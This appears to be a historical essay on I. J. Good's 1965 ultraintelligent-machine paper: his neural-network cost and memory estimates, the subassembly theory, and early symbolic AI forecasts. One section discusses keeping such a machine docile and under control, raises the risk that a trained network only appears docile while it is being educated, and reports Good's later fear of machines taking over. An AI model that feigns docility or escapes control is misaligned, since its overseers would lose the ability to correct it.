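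Because connecting so many parts with wires would be difficult, Good suggested giving many of them a tiny, very short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two artificial neurons would be connected if one transmitted at close to the frequency that the other received. More accurate tuning would strengthen the connection, and positive reinforcement would improve the tuning.

The calculation assumes that the machine must do as many operations as the brain, but Good recognised that this might be wrong. Neurons are unreliable, and some die during a person's lifetime, so the brain must do a good deal of duplicate work to remain efficient. If it used a thousand neurons where one reliable component would do, five thousand computers would be enough instead of five million. Good thought it "just possible" that ultraparallel working would not be essential, though he still objected to the waste in a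 conventional computer, where only a small proportion of the components are active at any one time. In his conclusions he no longer expressed this doubt, and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine "will need to be ultraparallel".

### Recall and the 450 million pairs

Good's other argument for parallel working was based on how people recall memories. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a conventional machine could already store that many without much difficulty. He was impressed instead by how people find the right memory among so many. Nerve signals travel much too slowly for a person to check memories one by one, so Good thought that people must use clues to search all their memories at once, as when someone calls out to ask whether there is a doctor in the house.

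He found further evidence in the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of how often different words occur, which requires the effort of recalling the rth most common word to be roughly proportional to log r. If people searched through a list in order of frequency, the effort would be proportional to r, and the 30,000th word would take a thousand times as much effort as the 30th, instead of about three times as much. This rules out a simple list, but a serial search through a branching index, with the common words near the start, can also find a word in a number of steps that grows with log r.

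To see what recall would demand of a computer, Good considered a vocabulary of 30,000 words. The machine is given several words and must find the one most closely associated with them. He measured the association between words A and B by

log [P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B))]

which is the logarithm of the factor by which the presence of one word raises the probability of the other. If "sea" is eight times as likely as usual in a passage that contains "salt", the factor is 8 and the association, with logarithms to base 2, is 3. In an example with invented numbers, the machine receives the words "salt" and "wave":

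| Candidate | Association with "salt" | Association with "wave" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Pepper | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hand | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the candidates are equally common and the two clues are independent, the machine should answer "sea".

There are 30,000 × 29,999 / 2, or about 450 million, pairs of words. Good thought it would hardly be practical to keep them all immediately accessible in a machine that was not ultraparallel. At eight bits each, they would take 3.6 billion bits, whereas von Neumann had put a computer's memory at up to a million bits. The machine could instead keep a separate list for each word, containing only the words appreciably associated with it. But many of these lists would be very long, and to recall anything the machine would have to compare the lists for all the recent words, which is slow.

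Adding up the totals is also only an approximation, because words in ordinary language depend on one another in larger groups. For example, "salt" and "wave" together may suggest something that neither suggests alone. There are about 4.5 trillion possible groups of three words. Good wrote that a neural network seemed "intuitively" to promise more flexibility in handling such groups.

Good preferred distributed memory, which the perceptron also had, to a network with one artificial neuron for each word. A one-neuron-per-word network would need about 900 million connections, one in each direction for every pair of neurons, and most of it would be idle at any moment. He adapted Hebb's cell assemblies to explain how a network with distributed memory could think.

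### Learning what words mean

An ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language well, so that an instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good also suspected that natural language, more than formal logic, was essential to scientific imagination. The machine would therefore need some physical representation of meaning.

One possibility was a "canonical language", in which every statement has a single standard form. "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Caesar died at the hand of Brutus" would reduce to the same expression, and the machine could store and compare these expressions instead of the sentences. Such a language would make nearly perfect translation of technical literature possible. But Good thought it would be extremely difficult to design and perhaps logically impossible, or that perhaps only an ultraintelligent machine could design it, in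 which case people could not use the language to build the first such machine.

One problem is that two statements can each be equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. Someone may accept "the room is chilly" as equivalent to "the room is cold", and "the room is cold" as equivalent to "the room is freezing", but not accept "the room is chilly" as equivalent to "the room is freezing". A system of standard forms has to divide such statements somewhere, and any division will separate some that people treat as the same.

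Good believed that a neural network might let people build the machine without first solving all the problems of meaning, which a canonical language would require. The network might learn meaning through positive and negative reinforcement, as a child does, and its instructor would need to know little more about the theory of meaning than a child's instructor does. Good made this conditional on choosing the network's parameters correctly and connecting it suitably to its input and output.

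Children show that a brain can learn language in this way. It was unclear whether an artificial network could, since the Mark I perceptron had only got as far as telling the letters X and E apart. Good said his theory was meant to give at least an intuitive justification for the belief, and that experiments would be laborious and expensive.

### What the machine would cost and be worth

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he estimated what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good used this value as his unit. He thought a million times as much, a "megakeynes", might not be too high a value for a machine that gave humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes in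 funding.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of simulating every neuron in a brain | 10^10 neurons × $10 | $100 billion |
| Value of the machine | 10^6 × £10^11 | £10^17 |
| Money that might be available | 10^-3 × £10^11 | £100 million |
| Chance of success needed to break even | £10^8 / £10^17 | 10^-9 |

On these figures, the money would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the machine. A retyped copy of the paper online gives Good's own figure for this chance as "108", with a note to check the superscript. He may have written 10^-8, which would be ten times the break-even chance.

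At ten dollars each, £100 million (then $280 million) would buy 28 million artificial neurons, less than a third of one per cent of the number in a brain. Even that price was optimistic, because it had to cover thousands of connections for each neuron. Good saw that it might be hard to raise even £100 million without first building the machine. He hoped that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough in the meantime to encourage large grants.

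The calculation also counts only the benefits. Good conceded that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, since the human race might become redundant. To include this, let p be the chance of building the machine, q the chance that it turns out well if built, V its value in that case, and C the cost. If a bad outcome is as bad as a good one is good, the project is worthwhile when

p · V · (2q − 1) > C

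If p is one in a thousand, the expected benefit is £20 trillion when q is 0.6, but there is an expected loss of the same amount when q is 0.4. The £100 million hardly matters either way. The case for building the machine therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is more likely to do good than harm, and Good did not estimate how likely that was.

Good also thought that builders could to some extent replace ingenuity with money. Ashby had suggested that a very wide class of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections and possible states. Good found this idea tempting. He supposed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be capable of being taught to become ultraintelligent, and that a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion might do equally well.

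Good gave these numbers as illustrations and did not derive them. At ten dollars a component, the well-designed machine would cost $10 billion and the careless one $100 trillion, so using more components in place of careful design would make sense only if components became thousands of times cheaper. He also did not think size alone would be enough. For instance, if a network had no inhibitory connections, activity could spread until all the neurons fired together. He cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and offered only the remark that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

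Good's wish to save on design also conflicted with his other advice. Nobody knew which features of the cortex mattered or how to scale them down to a smaller network, and without better theory, finding out might take too many experiments to be practical. In 1962 Good had passed on a warning from his colleague R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading if the networks are too small. If so, a builder who relied on size would have to spend much of the money before finding out whether the design worked.

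### Which steps support a neural network

Several of Good's steps would be just as good an argument for a superhuman machine of any other kind:

| Step | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity | An explosion, whatever the first machine is made of |
| Ultraintelligence costs about twice as much as human intelligence | A superhuman machine, once there is one at the human level |
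| The machine is worth a million keynes | Spending money on any promising design |
| The brain has billions of neurons working at once | A parallel machine, if the brain's work is not mostly duplication |
| Recall must search a great many associations quickly | A parallel machine, or a serial one with more memory and better indexes |
| A canonical language may be impossible | A machine that learns meaning |

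A parallel machine need not be a neural network, because many processors can apply explicit rules at the same time. A machine can also learn without being a neural network. The machine in Turing's talk of about 1951 learned from pleasure and pain by looking up past experiences in an index, and Good's own lists of associated words would come from counting words in texts. The case for a network is that it would both work in parallel and learn, as the brain already does. This is a fair reason to expect networks to succeed, but it gives little indication of how soon they would do so compared with other methods.

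Good seems to have known that this part of his argument was less secure. He assumed a neural network "for definiteness" and paired it with an ordinary computer for operations that people could formalise. He hoped that his theory would contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine did not contain a vast network. He also limited the forecast to the first machine, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones and he could not guess what principles they would use.

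In an interview three decades later, Good said he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat quotes him in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* and connects this view with an evaluation of the perceptron for IBM in 1960. The recollection fits Good's December 1958 lecture, in which he supported both approaches, better than it fits his 1965 paper, in which he called a network most likely.

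### Keeping the machine under control

In the best-known sentence of the 1965 paper, Good wrote that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. But a machine that would honestly tell people how to control it is already largely under control, and Good did not say how to make one.

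Good's preference for neural networks makes his condition that the machine be docile harder to meet. In 1962 he wrote that reinforcement was liable to produce decisions whose logic the designers did not fully understand. Good did not connect this to docility, but designers who could not follow a machine's reasons would also find it hard to tell whether it was docile or only behaved that way during its education.

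In 1962, Good wanted there eventually to be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to join together, which might lead to world government. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he again emphasised both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers.

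By 1998 Good had lost most of his hope. In a biographical note written in the third person for an award, he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. Barrat, who got the note from Good's former assistant, describes it as a U-turn. Good had changed his mind about which outcome to expect, but he had already named extermination as a possibility forty years earlier at IBM.

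## Good's subassembly theory of how such a machine would think

Good devoted the longest part of his 1965 paper, about 20 of its roughly 50 pages, to a "subassembly" theory of the brain, which he expected to explain part of the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine. He started from Hebb's cell assemblies, each of which stands for one idea. Hebb had described a train of thought as a chain of these assemblies. Good wanted to know how the brain picks the next assembly, since the choice often depends on much more than the previous one.

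### From one thought to the next

In Good's version, an assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase. It is active for a quarter to half a second, though he generally used the higher figure. During that time it inhibits the rest of the cortex enough to keep any other assembly from becoming very active. Then it tires and breaks up, but its more densely connected parts, which Good called subassemblies, continue to fire. These typically last about ten seconds, but can last from one second to several minutes.

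If each assembly lasts half a second, a ten-second sentence corresponds to about 20 assemblies, so remnants of many are active at any moment. Good supposed that the next assembly depends on these remnants, the assembly that was just dominant, and what the senses are receiving. Two assemblies are associated largely because they share subassemblies, so the remnants of one are already part of the other. A small fraction of a well-formed assembly's subassemblies is enough to set it off, which he thought was why practised readers don't have to look at all the print.

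If assemblies B and C have just been active, Good measured their tendency to activate A as

|A·B| + |A·C| − |A·B·C|

Here |A·B| is the current strength of the subassemblies that A and B share. The last term is the strength of the subassemblies common to all three, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose "sea" shares subassemblies of strength 5 with "salt" and strength 4 with "wave", and subassemblies of strength 1 belong to all three words. The tendency to think of "sea" is then 8. The last term can only reduce the total, so two clues together never count for more than the sum of their separate effects, although in ordinary language they sometimes should.

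Good's most detailed example is the recitation of pi, which begins 3.14159265. He mentioned that A. C. Aitken and Tom Lehrer could repeat several hundred digits. Suppose the reciter has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The last digit cannot determine the next by itself, because the first 1 comes before a 4 and the second before a 5. But if no sequence of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, any six in a row determine the seventh. After 415926, for instance, the next digit is 5.

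The brain would then need a record of the last six digits in order, and subassemblies can provide one because they stop firing at different times. To simplify, suppose that each assembly leaves six subassemblies active when it stops, and that one of them dies out with each further digit. Just after 415926, the following remain:

| Digit recited | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
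| Subassemblies still active | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The same digits in another order would leave a different set. In a practised reciter, this particular set activates the assembly for 5.

The next step is harder because the last six digits are now 159265, which contain two 5s. When the assembly for 5 fires a second time, it presumably reactivates all its subassemblies and covers up the trace of the first firing. About 85 per cent of random six-digit sequences contain a repeated digit. The remaining traces may still be enough to select the next digit, but they no longer identify all six. Good did not discuss this problem, but he thought it likely that a calculating prodigy would have an assembly for each of the hundred pairs of digits, which would make repetitions rarer.

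If the reciter slows down, more subassemblies die out between digits, until too few are left to determine the next one. Good noted that the slowest workable pace would give information about how many subassemblies there are and how long they last, but he reported no experiment to measure it. He also used the theory to explain why sleepy people repeat their thoughts. In his account, when there is little other activity in the cortex, an assembly can recover from fatigue and be set off again by its own remnants.

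### A thirtieth of the cortex for each word

Good wanted each word to involve a large part of the cortex, and he took the idea from a method of indexing documents with punched cards. Each card has N positions, and each index term has its own set of v positions, chosen at random. To index a document under m terms, the librarian punches the positions for all m terms on its card. To find documents indexed under a term, the librarian pulls out every card with holes in all of that term's positions.

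One term leaves a given position unpunched with probability 1 − v/N, so all m terms leave it unpunched with probability (1 − v/N)^m. Good wanted about half the positions punched, because this allows the greatest variety of cards. Therefore

(1 − v/N)^m = 1/2, and v/N = 1 − 2^(−1/m)

For 20 terms, v/N is about 3.4 per cent, so each term would have 34 holes on a card with 1,000 positions. An irrelevant card with half its positions punched would have all 34 by chance about once in 17 billion times. The card could also serve far more than 1,000 different terms, which would be the limit if each term had its own position.

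In the analogy, neurons correspond to positions and words to index terms, so the memory is distributed. Good gave the formula in his 1958 lecture, and in 1965 he used it to estimate how much of the cortex one word occupies. He chose m = 20 because the game of Twenty Questions is reasonably fair, and got about a thirtieth of the cortex, or roughly 170 million neurons.

Good called this figure "not much better than a guess". Nothing known about the brain corresponded to the 20 terms on one card. The card also carries all its terms at once, with half its positions punched, whereas an active assembly suppresses its rivals. In an example later in the paper, he supposed that only a fifteenth of the cortex is active at any moment.

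Some evidence seemed to point the other way. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had found that electrically stimulating a small area of the cortex could prevent a person from recalling part of their vocabulary, which might suggest that those words were stored there. Good replied that stimulating a special point could inhibit a large network of neurons elsewhere.

The estimate of a thirtieth also limits how many ideas the network can relate to one another directly. If assemblies are unrelated to begin with, two of them have about 1/30² of the cortex in common, three have 1/30³, and so on. With five billion neurons, this gives:

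| Assemblies | Neurons common to all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million |
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 185,000 |
| 4 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 206 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.2 |

If q assemblies share even one neuron, 30^q is at most five billion, so q is at most log₃₀(5 × 10⁹), or about 6.6. The practical limit is probably lower, because seven neurons are hardly enough to form a group that keeps itself active.

Good did not think this was a serious disadvantage, because statisticians can usually ignore the combined effects of many factors. He compared the limit with an experiment on memory for texts of up to fifty words. People remembered meaningless texts about as well as meaningful ones, as long as each word was likely to follow the previous five. The numbers agree fairly well, but the experiment tested immediate recall and does not show that the limit comes from shared neurons.

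Sharing neurons between assemblies also helped Good answer an objection to Hebb from the psychologist F. H. Allport. Allport argued that if the assembly for a whole object consists of the assemblies for its parts, people should see the whole and the parts equally vividly at the same time, but they do not. In Good's theory, the assembly for the whole contains only some of the neurons from each part's assembly, along with neurons that belong to none of them. It can therefore fire without fully activating the assembly for any part.

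### Why the network needs inhibition

Hebb had not included inhibition in his theory, and his student Peter Milner argued that the assemblies could not work without it. Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, compared the cortex to a nuclear reactor, which runs steadily when each fission causes, on average, one more. If the number of neutrons rises, this average falls slightly and the reactor settles down. In Hebb's network, however, impulses reinforce one another more as more neurons fire, so each neuron can set off more others. Activity therefore either dies out or grows until every neuron fires as fast as it can. Milner called these states "full off" and "full on", and neither resembles a cell assembly.

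Milner therefore added inhibitory neurons with short fibres. When an ordinary neuron fires, it also excites nearby inhibitory neurons, which keep its neighbours from firing. If one neuron can fire ten others when there is no inhibition, activity at first spreads from one neuron to ten and then to a hundred. More and more impulses then arrive in inhibited areas, until only one in ten has any effect and the number of active neurons stays constant. Eventually the active neurons tire, inhibition weakens, and another group takes over. Milner acknowledged that he had to assume suitable values for the strengths of excitation and inhibition, because nobody had measured them well enough.

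Rochester, Holland, Haibt and Duda of IBM had already simulated Hebb's and Milner's theories on an IBM 704. They reported in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* (1956) that cell assemblies formed in an initially unorganised network. Some assemblies grew and others split up, but they did "not yet act just as the theory requires". The researchers also demonstrated a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. Their results gave some support to the idea that assemblies can form through experience, but did not test Good's account of how subassemblies select the next thought.

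Good accepted that inhibition was necessary but doubted Milner's arrangement, in which every active neuron inhibits its neighbours. An assembly would then have to resemble a three-dimensional fishing net, with inhibited neurons in the holes, and Good found it hard to believe that enough different assemblies could all have this form. He added a central control, based on Penfield's proposal that an older region deep in the brain governs the cortex. This control would inhibit the inactive parts of the cortex when total activity was high, and encourage activity when it was low. An assembly could then have almost any pattern.

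He still had no proof that a very large number of assemblies could exist in one network. If mathematics could not settle the question, he suggested running smaller trials and then experimenting with a network of about five billion artificial neurons (50 × 10,000 × 10,000), as many as in the cortex. Bowles, in *Investigating the Storage Capacity of a Network of Cell Assemblies*, later simulated networks of assemblies on a computer and found it feasible to give the assemblies all the properties predicted for those in the brain. *Tracing Recurrent Activity in Cognitive Elements* describes TRACE, a model of a single assembly. The paper also treats Milner's inhibition as critical, and its model adds fatigue and temporary changes in connection strength as further controls.

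Too much inhibition would silence the network, so Good estimated how many inhibitory synapses each neuron could have. Let m be this number, and let b be the proportion of the cortex that is active. He assumed random connections and, like McCulloch and Pitts, supposed that a single active inhibitory input stops a neuron from firing. A neuron escapes inhibition only if all m of the neurons that could inhibit it are silent, which has a probability of (1 − b)^m. The active neurons must all be among those that escape, so

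b < (1 − b)^m, and therefore m < log b / log(1 − b)

If b is 1/15, for example with a thirtieth of the cortex in the dominant assembly and another thirtieth in leftover subassemblies, m must be less than about 39. A retyped copy of the paper gives the limit as 52, a slip by either Good or the typist. With 52 inhibitory synapses, only 2.8 per cent of neurons would escape inhibition, less than the 6.7 per cent that are supposed to be active.

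Good noticed that the cortex has about 2^32 neurons, which one cell could produce through 32 rounds of division. He conjectured that each neuron might gain one inhibitory synapse per generation, for a total of 31, which is within the limit. He offered the calculation only to illustrate how a quantitative theory might develop, and considered it much more speculative than the rest.

### Subassemblies or primed neurons

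Milner had another explanation of how earlier thoughts influence later ones. Impulses that reach a neuron without firing it may "prime" it, making it easier to fire for many seconds. If several earlier assemblies have primed the same neurons, those neurons are especially likely to fire next. Priming does not require any neurons to stay active, whereas Good's subassemblies must continue to fire.

Good thought subassemblies explained the order of thoughts more naturally, but he saw no need to choose. The brain is so complicated that it may well use several mechanisms, and he warned against "Ockham's lobotomy", the removal of a theory merely because another seems sufficient. He gave each mechanism a place in a conjectural scheme of memory:

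| Memory | How long it lasts | Physical form |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | About half a second | The active assembly |
| Very short-term | Up to about 10 seconds, perhaps several minutes | Active subassemblies |
| Short-term | Up to about a day | Primed neurons |
| Medium-term | Up to about a month before the age of 30, or a week after 50 | Strengths of synapses |
| Long-term | Up to a hundred years | Strengths of synapses, with some detail lost |

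A day is far longer than the many seconds Milner had proposed for priming. The theory is also hard to refute because it has two mechanisms with similar effects, and one can account for whatever the other fails to explain.

### Learning in small random steps

Long-term memory depends on the strengths of the synapses, and Good proposed that each synapse has only a few possible strengths. Each time a synapse helps to fire or inhibit a neuron, its strength has a small probability of rising one step, and when the synapse goes unused for some time, its strength has a small probability of falling one step. The stronger the synapse already is, the less likely it is to strengthen and the more likely it is to weaken.

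The downward steps correct a fault in the simple form of Hebb's rule, which only strengthens connections. Each neuron belongs to many assemblies, so its synapses are used often. If every use strengthened them, too many would reach their maximum strength. Fixed steps also help explain how a memory can survive for years, since a synapse usually stays exactly as it is.

Good made the changes random because otherwise the strengths would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful. An assembly is so large that only a small fraction of its synapses need to change at a time. If it has 170 million neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and a thirtieth of those synapses come from other neurons in the assembly, it has more than five billion internal synapses. If each of these has a one per cent chance of growing stronger when the assembly fires, more than 50 million will do so.

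Good also concluded from this rule that a memory loses detail and becomes stereotyped as it ages, even if the person often recalls the event. This happens because some of the synapses involved move down and the weaker subassemblies become detached, although what remains may be deeply engraved. An ultraintelligent machine could avoid this loss by also keeping a complete record of its experiences on film.

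Good relied on reward and punishment to educate the machine, but the rule does not include either. He supposed that a child's brain has pleasure centres that become active when the child successfully imitates a sound, but he did not explain how they alter the probabilities at the right synapses. Milner had suggested that a reward speeds up learning by increasing the general activity of the cortex. Danger also increases activity, however, so this does not explain how an animal learns to avoid something, and Milner admitted that he would need further assumptions to explain avoidance.

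### Meaning as a change in the next thought

Good hoped to do without a canonical language, so he needed some idea of what form meaning would take in a network. He proposed that when a person understands a statement, its meaning is physically present in the subassemblies it leaves behind, which make some later thoughts more likely and others less so.

To express this mathematically, let H be the statement, A a possible next assembly, S the preceding sequence of assemblies, and G the person's psychological "set", or readiness to think in a certain way. Good represented the meaning of H by the values of

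log [P(A | S, G, H) / P(A | S, G, not H)]

for every possible A, S and G. The first probability applies if a trusted informant has said that H is true, and the second if the informant has said that it is false. For the statement "the ice is thin", made to somebody about to cross a frozen pond, a few of the values might be as follows, with invented probabilities and logarithms to base 2:

| Next thought | Told that the ice is thin | Told that it is not thin | Value |
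|---|---|---|---|
| Walking round the pond | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Skating across | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3 |
| Having lunch | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The opposite statement has the same values with the signs reversed. Good considered comparing the first probability with the one that applies when nobody has said anything about H. But the two would then hardly differ for somebody who already knew that the ice was thin, even though the sentence means no less to that person.

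In Good's theory, statements can be close in meaning to different degrees, because the subassemblies they leave behind, or their effects, can be more or less alike. The theory therefore avoids the difficulty that a canonical language has with statements that a room is chilly, cold or freezing.

Good argued that storing meanings instead of wordings also saves a great deal of memory. If people could express every proposition in 100 ways, the brain would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 connections to associate two propositions by their wordings, instead of one between their meanings. The figure of 100 was a pure guess, but even with only ten wordings each, storing meanings would reduce the number of connections by a factor of 100.

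The formula is much less useful as a practical definition. It requires probabilities for every possible train of thought, and an experimenter would have to know which assembly was active at each moment. It also counts any effect on the next thought, including an effect of a sentence's poetic sound. Good suggested approaching literal meaning by considering only literal-minded people and robots. He called the formula a first approximation and thought measures of causation might be better.

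### Clumps of words

Most pairs of words rarely or never occur together, so a machine that only counts how often they do will miss many associations. Good gave the example of "ferry" and "fare". People can see these words are related even if they have never thought of them together, because they know that "bus" and "fare" are related and that a ferry is somewhat like a bus. Uttley's learning machines relied on frequencies alone, so they could not make this inference.

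Good proposed that a machine should find "clumps" of words that occur with many of the same other words. In a network, an active assembly would slightly activate all the assemblies closely associated with it, which would slightly activate others. A whole clump could become faintly active, and a new assembly might then form to represent it. If the clump included buses and ferries, the new assembly might stand for "vehicle". Because the faint activity is unconscious, the new idea would seem to come as a flash of inspiration. Good thought that sleep might give the brain time for this work, and that even an ultraintelligent machine might benefit from periods of rest.

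Good considered making this process work one of the most vital problems in the machine's design. But he described the process only in outline, and did not show that the new assembly would represent a sensible category rather than an accidental one.

Good was more exact about how an ordinary computer could find clumps. It would start with a table of how often each index term occurs in each document, add a small constant to every entry, and take logarithms. It would then adjust the rows and columns until each added up to zero. The resulting table is B, and B′ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The eigenvectors of BB′ (vectors that multiplication by BB′ only rescales) give each term a list of numbers, and those of B′B give each document a list of the same length. The relevance of a term to a document is the correlation between their two lists.

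A small invented example shows what the eigenvectors can find:

| Term | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ferry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Violin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cello | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The most important eigenvector gives the four terms the values 0.60, 0.37, −0.37 and −0.60, and the four documents 0.37, 0.60, −0.60 and −0.37. This separates transport from music. "Ferry" and document 1 both have positive values, so they belong together, although the word does not occur in that document. "Bus" links them because it occurs in document 1 and also appears with "ferry" in document 2.

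Latent semantic analysis, which other researchers developed in the late 1980s, is very similar but keeps only the most important eigenvectors. Good's method used all those with nonzero eigenvalues and weighted them equally. In this example, the less important ones outweigh the first, so the correlation between "ferry" and document 1 is negative. Good had found most of the later method, but he did not discard the less important eigenvectors, which is the step that makes the inference he wanted possible.

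Good did not try the eigenvector method, and expected the amount of calculation to be "exceedingly great". He also described a less computationally demanding method, which repeatedly divides the terms and documents into two matching groups, and thought a next-generation computer might be able to carry it out.

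## The rival forecast: intelligence from symbol-processing programs

Good had a detailed theory of how a large network might think but no machine to try it on, while researchers using the symbolic approach already had working programs. The best known early program was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the mid-1950s. Its success encouraged Newell and Simon to forecast machines that would handle every kind of problem people can, and they saw no need to build such machines from artificial neurons.

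### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

The program tried to prove theorems from the early part of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. It started with five axioms. A computer could in principle generate proofs until one ended in the right theorem, but the number of possible proofs grows too quickly for this to be practical. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search but may fail. The main one was to work backwards from the theorem.

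In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1961) outlined how the program looks for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which the goal would follow in one step. If that step requires another statement, the program makes that statement a subproblem and treats it in the same way as the original goal.

The program uses two main kinds of step, detachment and chaining. To prove G by detachment, it finds a theorem of the form "F implies G" and takes F as its subproblem. To prove "F implies H" by chaining, it finds a theorem "G implies H" and takes "F implies G" as its subproblem. The program can also substitute any expression for a letter in an axiom and rewrite "x implies y" as "not-x or y".

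Suppose the goal is "p implies p", and the program has these three of the *Principia* axioms:

1. (x or x) implies x
2. x implies (y or x)
3. (x or y) implies (y or x)

No substitution turns any of them directly into the goal. A simplified search then runs as follows:

| Method | Axiom | Subproblem | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | 1 | (p implies p) or (p implies p) | More complicated than the goal, so the program puts it off |
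| Detachment | 2 | p | Not a theorem, since p may be false |
| Detachment | 3 | p or not-p | True, but no easier than the goal |
| Chaining | 1 | p implies (p or p) | Follows from axiom 2, with p for both letters |

The proof is now complete, because p implies (p or p), which implies p. The program's developers tried several heuristics for avoiding the dead ends, including tests for simpler subproblems and for expressions that were probably false. Minsky found it curious that none of these, alone or together, made the program much more efficient overall.

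The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than its inventors had expected, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Minsky called the program a landmark but "not by human standards a brilliant success". The logician Hao Wang objected that other mechanical methods could prove the same theorems with far less work, and would eventually prove any provable statement of this kind. Wang was right about these theorems, but Minsky replied that Newell, Shaw and Simon were studying how to solve difficult problems in general, and that Wang's method could not build on earlier results, as a mathematician has to.

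Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was less closely tied to one subject. It compares what it has with what it wants, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that type. In an example that Minsky reviewed, it has to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S":

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
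| S and (not-P implies Q) | S is on the wrong side of "and" | Swap the two sides |
| (not-P implies Q) and S | "Implies" instead of "or" | Rewrite as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and S | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap them |
| (Q or P) and S | None | Stop |

The same procedure can work in any field for which somebody can supply the table, though supplying it may be most of the work. The example is easy because each operation removes one difference without creating another.

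### Four predictions for 1967

Simon announced the best-known forecasts for symbol-processing programs in an address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon and Newell admitted that there were still very few successful heuristic programs, but said that the world now contained machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

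The mathematician Richard Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words about machines without defining them carefully. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount.

They made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

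The chess prediction came true in substance, but thirty years late. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, though the title was not at stake. It won by search, not with a trained neural network. A search program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. If the replies to one move score 9 and 1, and the replies to another score 4 and 3, the program chooses the second move because its worst score is 3 rather than 1.

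Minsky wrote in 1961 that even a very crude scoring method would give a "devastating game" if the machine could look 20 levels ahead, but that the largest computers could manage only about six. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Its victory therefore supports the symbolic school's claim that a programmed search could beat the best human player. It gives less support to Newell and Simon's hope that programs would succeed by imitating human heuristics, because no person examines nearly that many positions.

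No computer had discovered and proved an important theorem by 1967. The Logic Theorist had found a new proof, but the theorem was already known. In 1996 a symbolic program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. People had stated the conjecture, so the program supplied only the proof. AI systems have since proved much more famous results, but the leading systems are based on neural networks.

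The prediction about music is harder to judge, since it does not specify which critics have to agree. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and a judge Simon considered competent had told him the results were aesthetically interesting. General acceptance by critics would have required much more, and computer music did not have it by 1967. Thirty years later, some listeners mistook a piece by the composer David Cope's program for a work by Bach.

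Many psychologists came to describe thinking as information processing, and some wrote their theories as programs, such as Simon and Edward Feigenbaum's EPAM, which modelled how people memorise syllables. Most psychological theories never took this form. But the prediction also allowed for "qualitative statements" about programs, a phrase so vague that a sympathetic judge could count much of later cognitive psychology in its favour.

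With three years left before the deadline, Simon told *Fortune* magazine that he stood by the forecast (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). The same article reported that no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), he went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do" (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*). This claim was broader than any of the four predictions, and no machine came close to fulfilling it by 1985.

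### Why Minsky gave up on neural networks

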